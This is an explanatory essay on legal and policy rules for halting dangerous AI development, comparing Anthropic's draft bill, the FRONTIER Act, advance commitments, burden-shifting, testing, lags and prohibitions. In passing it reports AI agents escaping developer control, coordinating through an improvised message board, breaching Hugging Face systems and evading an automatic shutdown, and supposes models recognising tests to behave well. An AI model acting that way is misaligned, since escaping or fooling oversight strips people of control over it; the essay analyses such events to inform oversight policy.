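In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The injuries would have to be serious, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's AI laws set similar thresholds, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

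The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority and would need an order from a federal judge. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who examine the models (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (*B* in the threshold formula). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use (*L*). The government's case would presumably be almost entirely about that harm.

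The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on this scale, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), so the government would have to prove that the risk exists, not that the disaster will happen. Under the ordinary standard in American civil cases, a judge could find the risk proved if they thought it more likely than not that a model had a 5% chance of killing thousands of people, provided that 5% counts as material.

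The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle, because it might mean either that the risk exists now or that the harm is about to happen. If a model has a flaw that attackers will probably need a year to exploit, the government could act now under the first reading but would have to wait under the second. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, supports the first reading by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

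Novara Media reports that Anthropic's draft would also require officials to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. A similar requirement helped defeat the American ban on asbestos. Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for less proof. It proposed that governments be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and it did not mention imminence.

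Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to criticism that the draft placed too high a burden of proof on the Commerce Department. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can in workplace-safety cases, but thought a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. Recent events support that concern. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to do the same to other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary celebrated the decision as a vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company. Review by an independent judge would be a check on such a power.

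Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that ordinary workplace dangers can't cause a permanent loss of control over the future, and that even for those dangers, officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He wants regulators to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later.

Workplace law also has a more useful definition of "imminent", which covers a danger that could cause death or serious injury before ordinary enforcement could remove it. By that definition, an AI disaster six months away is already imminent if the ordinary response takes seven months.

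Anthropic's draft would produce few false alarms, but it would work poorly when evidence of danger arrives late. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must report it within 72 hours, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period starts only when the evaluator finishes its assessment. The department must then build its own case while the model stays in use. The evaluators might also miss the danger, since they could certify themselves and the developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

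After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on overriding state law. Cimino was less specific about the standard for blocking a model, but accepted that it can't be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed".

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described "if-then commitments" in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The capability thresholds in company policies follow the same pattern.

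People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous ability can still accept a promise to halt development once it does. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects that the promise won't restrict them for decades, while someone who expects it next year gets a halt when it matters. False alarms should be uncommon because development continues until the ability appears. Agreeing beforehand also avoids months of argument after a warning.

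The developer still has to notice the ability in time. If it tests its models every three months and capability doubles every four months, a model could exceed the agreed level by as much as 68% before the next test. The trigger therefore has to be well below the level at which the model becomes dangerous, and the developer has to test more often if progress speeds up.

A list of triggers also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. One of the first signs of the Hugging Face attack was AI agents leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, which few people would have listed as a trigger before 2026. A broader trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outside computer, would catch more unforeseen dangers but also more harmless accidents.

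The main objection is that a company can withdraw its promise to pause when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment before it ever had to pause. A company can also keep its promise but judge for itself when it has met the conditions for resuming, as OpenAI did with Astra. The commitment would be much harder to escape if a law set the triggers for a pause and an outside body decided when a developer had met the conditions for resuming, but foreign competitors could still continue.

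### Modest evidence shifts the burden

A rule could place the burden of proof on critics at first, then shift it to the developer once there is some evidence of danger. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. The European Union already uses one to decide which models pose systemic risk, but developers of those models face extra duties rather than a halt. Under a rule for stopping AI development, the developer would have to answer the evidence within a set time or remain on hold.

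In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model therefore has an 11% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the law shifts the burden of proof to the developer when that chance is above 5%. The developer must then stop training and releasing the flagged model, and has 21 days to show that the chance of danger is below 1%.

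The developer then runs a more expensive test, which catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, the average results are as follows.

| Outcome | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| The first test raises no alarm, and development continues | 882 | 8 |
| The first test raises an alarm, and the second clears the model | 88 | 0.6 |
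| Both tests raise an alarm, and the model stays on hold | 10 | 11.4 |

A model that the second test clears has about a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, so the developer has met its burden of proof and may go ahead. Of the models still on hold, slightly more than half are dangerous. The hold delays 98 safe models, ten of them by more than three weeks and the rest by up to three weeks.

If critics had been required to show from the start that danger was more likely than not, they would have failed with the first test alone. The second test could have helped them, but they would have needed the developer's cooperation to run it. Shifting the burden to the developer gives it a reason to run that test quickly.

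The main weakness is the eight dangerous models that pass the first test, because their developers never have to respond. The figures would be worse if a model could recognise both tests and behave well in each. The hold on training during the 21 days matters because, if the developer could keep training and capability doubled every four months, the model could be about 13% more capable by the deadline than when it triggered the alarm.

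The FRONTIER Act would create a similar emergency power, though no bill in Congress works exactly like this. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could act without notice if the danger was too close to wait.

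This provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The secretary would then need to make a full written finding to keep the model on hold, which would support an order of up to 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order", so the government would still carry the burden of proof. But the model would already be on hold, and the government could start the hold with weaker evidence than it would need to continue it. Anthropic's draft would leave the model running until a judge was persuaded.

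The bill is also unusually clear about how a halt ends. Each order would have to describe any repair that would remove the danger and state the criteria for lifting the order, so the developer would know what it had to prove. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the criteria, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

One objection is that the power applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill, like Anthropic's draft, defines by a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but the government could act only on large events. Officials might learn of an escape like OpenAI's in September and have no power to make the company stop and explain what happened before continuing.

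The other objection is that the power could be abused. For up to 45 days, the secretary would be both accuser and judge, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An administration that disliked a company could use thin evidence to hold up its newest model for six weeks, a long time in this industry, though it could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Letting a judge review the order within a few days, while the model stayed on hold, would reduce this danger and still allow a quick stop.

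### Compulsory tests and evaluators inside the company

The burden of proof can shift only if someone finds evidence of danger, and developers may not look for it unless they have to. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The company also wants limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as systems become more capable and independent. It asks legislators to create emergency powers in advance. These would start with demands for information and further tests, and extend to restrictions on computing power if necessary.

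A law that requires testing also needs a rule for inconclusive results, because a test alone does not settle who carries the burden of proof. In the hypothetical biology test with 80 novices, the result was compatible with both a harmless model and a dangerous one. If the developer may release the model anyway, the law produces evidence but leaves the burden with the government. If the developer must wait until officials are satisfied, the law is a form of approval regulation, with the delays and protection that drug approval brings.

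Microsoft wants the tests to inform decisions about what may proceed and with which safeguards, but its summary sets no standard of proof for those decisions. The summary calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to prohibit the most dangerous abilities. Participants would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Tests before release also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never have faced such a test, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would cover more of the time before release. Two of its five principles would make developers assess risks and undergo tests and audits. The other three would embed evaluators in the companies, set speed limits that rule out full recursive self-improvement, and slow the pace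 at the frontier.

Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September, who have access similar to an employee's. They could help outsiders discover warnings sooner, because they wouldn't have to wait for the company to publish anything. But OpenAI's own employees saw the first signs of trouble in May and did not connect them with later ones. Evaluators would need to be responsible for connecting such signs and required to report them, and somebody outside the company would need the power to act on the report.

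In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. A speed limit on this process could apply even if nobody had shown that any particular model was dangerous, but it would need an agreed measure of progress.

Suppose the law forbids a company from averaging more than twice the normal rate of progress over the past six months. If the company's rate suddenly triples, the average takes three months to reach the limit, and by then the company has made nine months' worth of normal progress. Averaging over one month would catch the change in about two weeks, but it would also cause more false alarms, because a single lucky discovery might be enough to stop a company.

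Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Development therefore continues by default, and Anthropic judges the evidence against it. Outside evaluators would improve the evidence, but the company would still decide unless the law gave the decision to someone else.

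### Limits without a finding about any model

Westover doubts that auditors would reject dangerous models, so he wants limits that don't depend on their judgment. As a temporary measure, he suggests that American AI companies not use any model made in the last six months for AI research and development. Alternatively, the law could forbid them to use models made after January 2026 for this purpose, or cap their spending on computing power for AI research, for example at zero or at 10% of the level at the end of 2026.

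He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff. A driver who plans to brake only near the edge takes a serious risk even if she knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than she expects. OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when its automatic shutdown failed to stop an escaped agent.

Lawmakers would still need some evidence to pass these rules, but only once, and only about AI development in general. The limit would then apply to the next model without anyone having to prove anything about that model. Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and the companies' poor security already show that continuing at full speed is unsafe.

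The six-month lag is the mildest of his suggestions. A company could still train a new model and sell it to customers, but would have to wait six months before using it to build the next one. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month-old model is about a third as capable as the newest, so AI would contribute less to its own development. Researchers would also have six months to study each model before it helped build another.

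This rule would restrict every safe model unnecessarily, but only slightly, since the company would lose one valuable use of it for half a year. Patients, businesses and other customers would lose much less than the company, at least at first. The cap on computing power would delay future models more directly, and a cap of zero would nearly halt AI research.

The lag protects against runaway automated research, but not against every missed danger. A new model could still help a customer plan a cyberattack, or escape during a test unrelated to building its successor. If six months of study failed to reveal a hidden flaw, the company could then use the flawed model for research.

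Enforcement would be difficult because inspectors would have to tell AI research from other work. An engineer might use the newest model to repair a billing system one day and a training system the next. Safety research would be harder to handle, because restricting it would slow down the work that the extra time was meant for, while exempting it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety research.

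Westover argues that the United States is several months ahead of China, and that its real lead is larger because much Chinese progress builds on American advances. If he is right, slowing American development would also slow China's somewhat. But the United States would eventually lose its lead, and he sets no date for lifting the limits. He sees them as a stopgap while companies improve their security, researchers develop a science of risk assessment and governments seek an international ban, any of which might take years. A legislature could partly address this by making the limits expire after a year unless it renewed them based on new evidence.

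### Prohibition until someone shows safety

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

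The statement puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build. Unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, the prohibition has no fixed end date. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus, who would ask them, or how to measure public support. If a small minority of experts could prevent a consensus indefinitely, the prohibition might never end.

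The statement also leaves open how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a more detailed international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. To make cheating harder, governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People could keep using existing models.

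A limit on computing power is much easier to check than a limit on danger, but it becomes less effective over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in about two years. MIRI's agreement would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. This research would be harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre, because it may need only a few people and modest equipment.

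A prohibition handles late evidence better than any of the other proposals, because nobody has to recognise the danger before development stops. It also does the most to prevent missed dangers, as long as countries obey it and the limit stays low enough. But it would block every safe model above the limit too, and people would get none of those models' benefits, including any medical advances, until somebody proved the models safe.

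Safety might be hard to prove without building new models. Amodei argues that researchers can learn far more about alignment from current models than they could from the models of 2023. They could keep studying today's models under a prohibition, and a few years of that work might answer many questions. But if some dangers appear only in stronger models, researchers might never get the evidence needed to lift the prohibition unless an exception let them build such a model under close supervision.

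The most serious objection is that some countries might refuse to join or secretly cheat. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first is a strong argument against a prohibition in democracies alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that includes China and lets each side inspect the other. The remaining dispute is over whether inspections would work and what members would do about a violation. Westover supports an international ban, but if negotiations fail he would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time for safety work. That could start a conflict between nuclear powers, and under Steel's test of proportionality, a precaution that creates a credible risk of catastrophe undermines the argument for it.

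### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

The events of summer 2026 give a rough test of how early each rule might have been triggered. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, a security alert followed on 27 June, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the agents before 11 July? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government proves danger in court | Almost certainly not | Nobody outside OpenAI knew of the problem, and the actual harm was far below the threshold |
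| Commitments made in advance | Possibly, in late May | Unauthorised internet access would have had to be an agreed trigger, and the team that saw it would have had to report it |
| Shifting burden | Possibly, on 27 June | OpenAI would have had to explain the security alert before continuing |
| Testing before release | No | OpenAI did not plan to release the model behind most of the attack |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly, in June | They might have connected the alert with the signs from May, but would have needed someone able to act |
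| Six-month lag | Probably not | The agents were taking hacking tests, not doing AI research |
| Prohibition above a computing limit | Yes, if it was already in force | OpenAI could not have trained the model |

The three rules marked "possibly" all depend on someone reporting a small warning sign and on a low threshold for acting on it. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have been harder to justify, because officials would have had to treat a message board and a few unauthorised connections as evidence of a catastrophic risk.

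The prohibition is the only rule in the table that would have stopped development in time without anyone first detecting a danger. It would also have prevented Claude Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic found thousands of serious software flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can fix known flaws, but attackers with a similar model can exploit any that remain.
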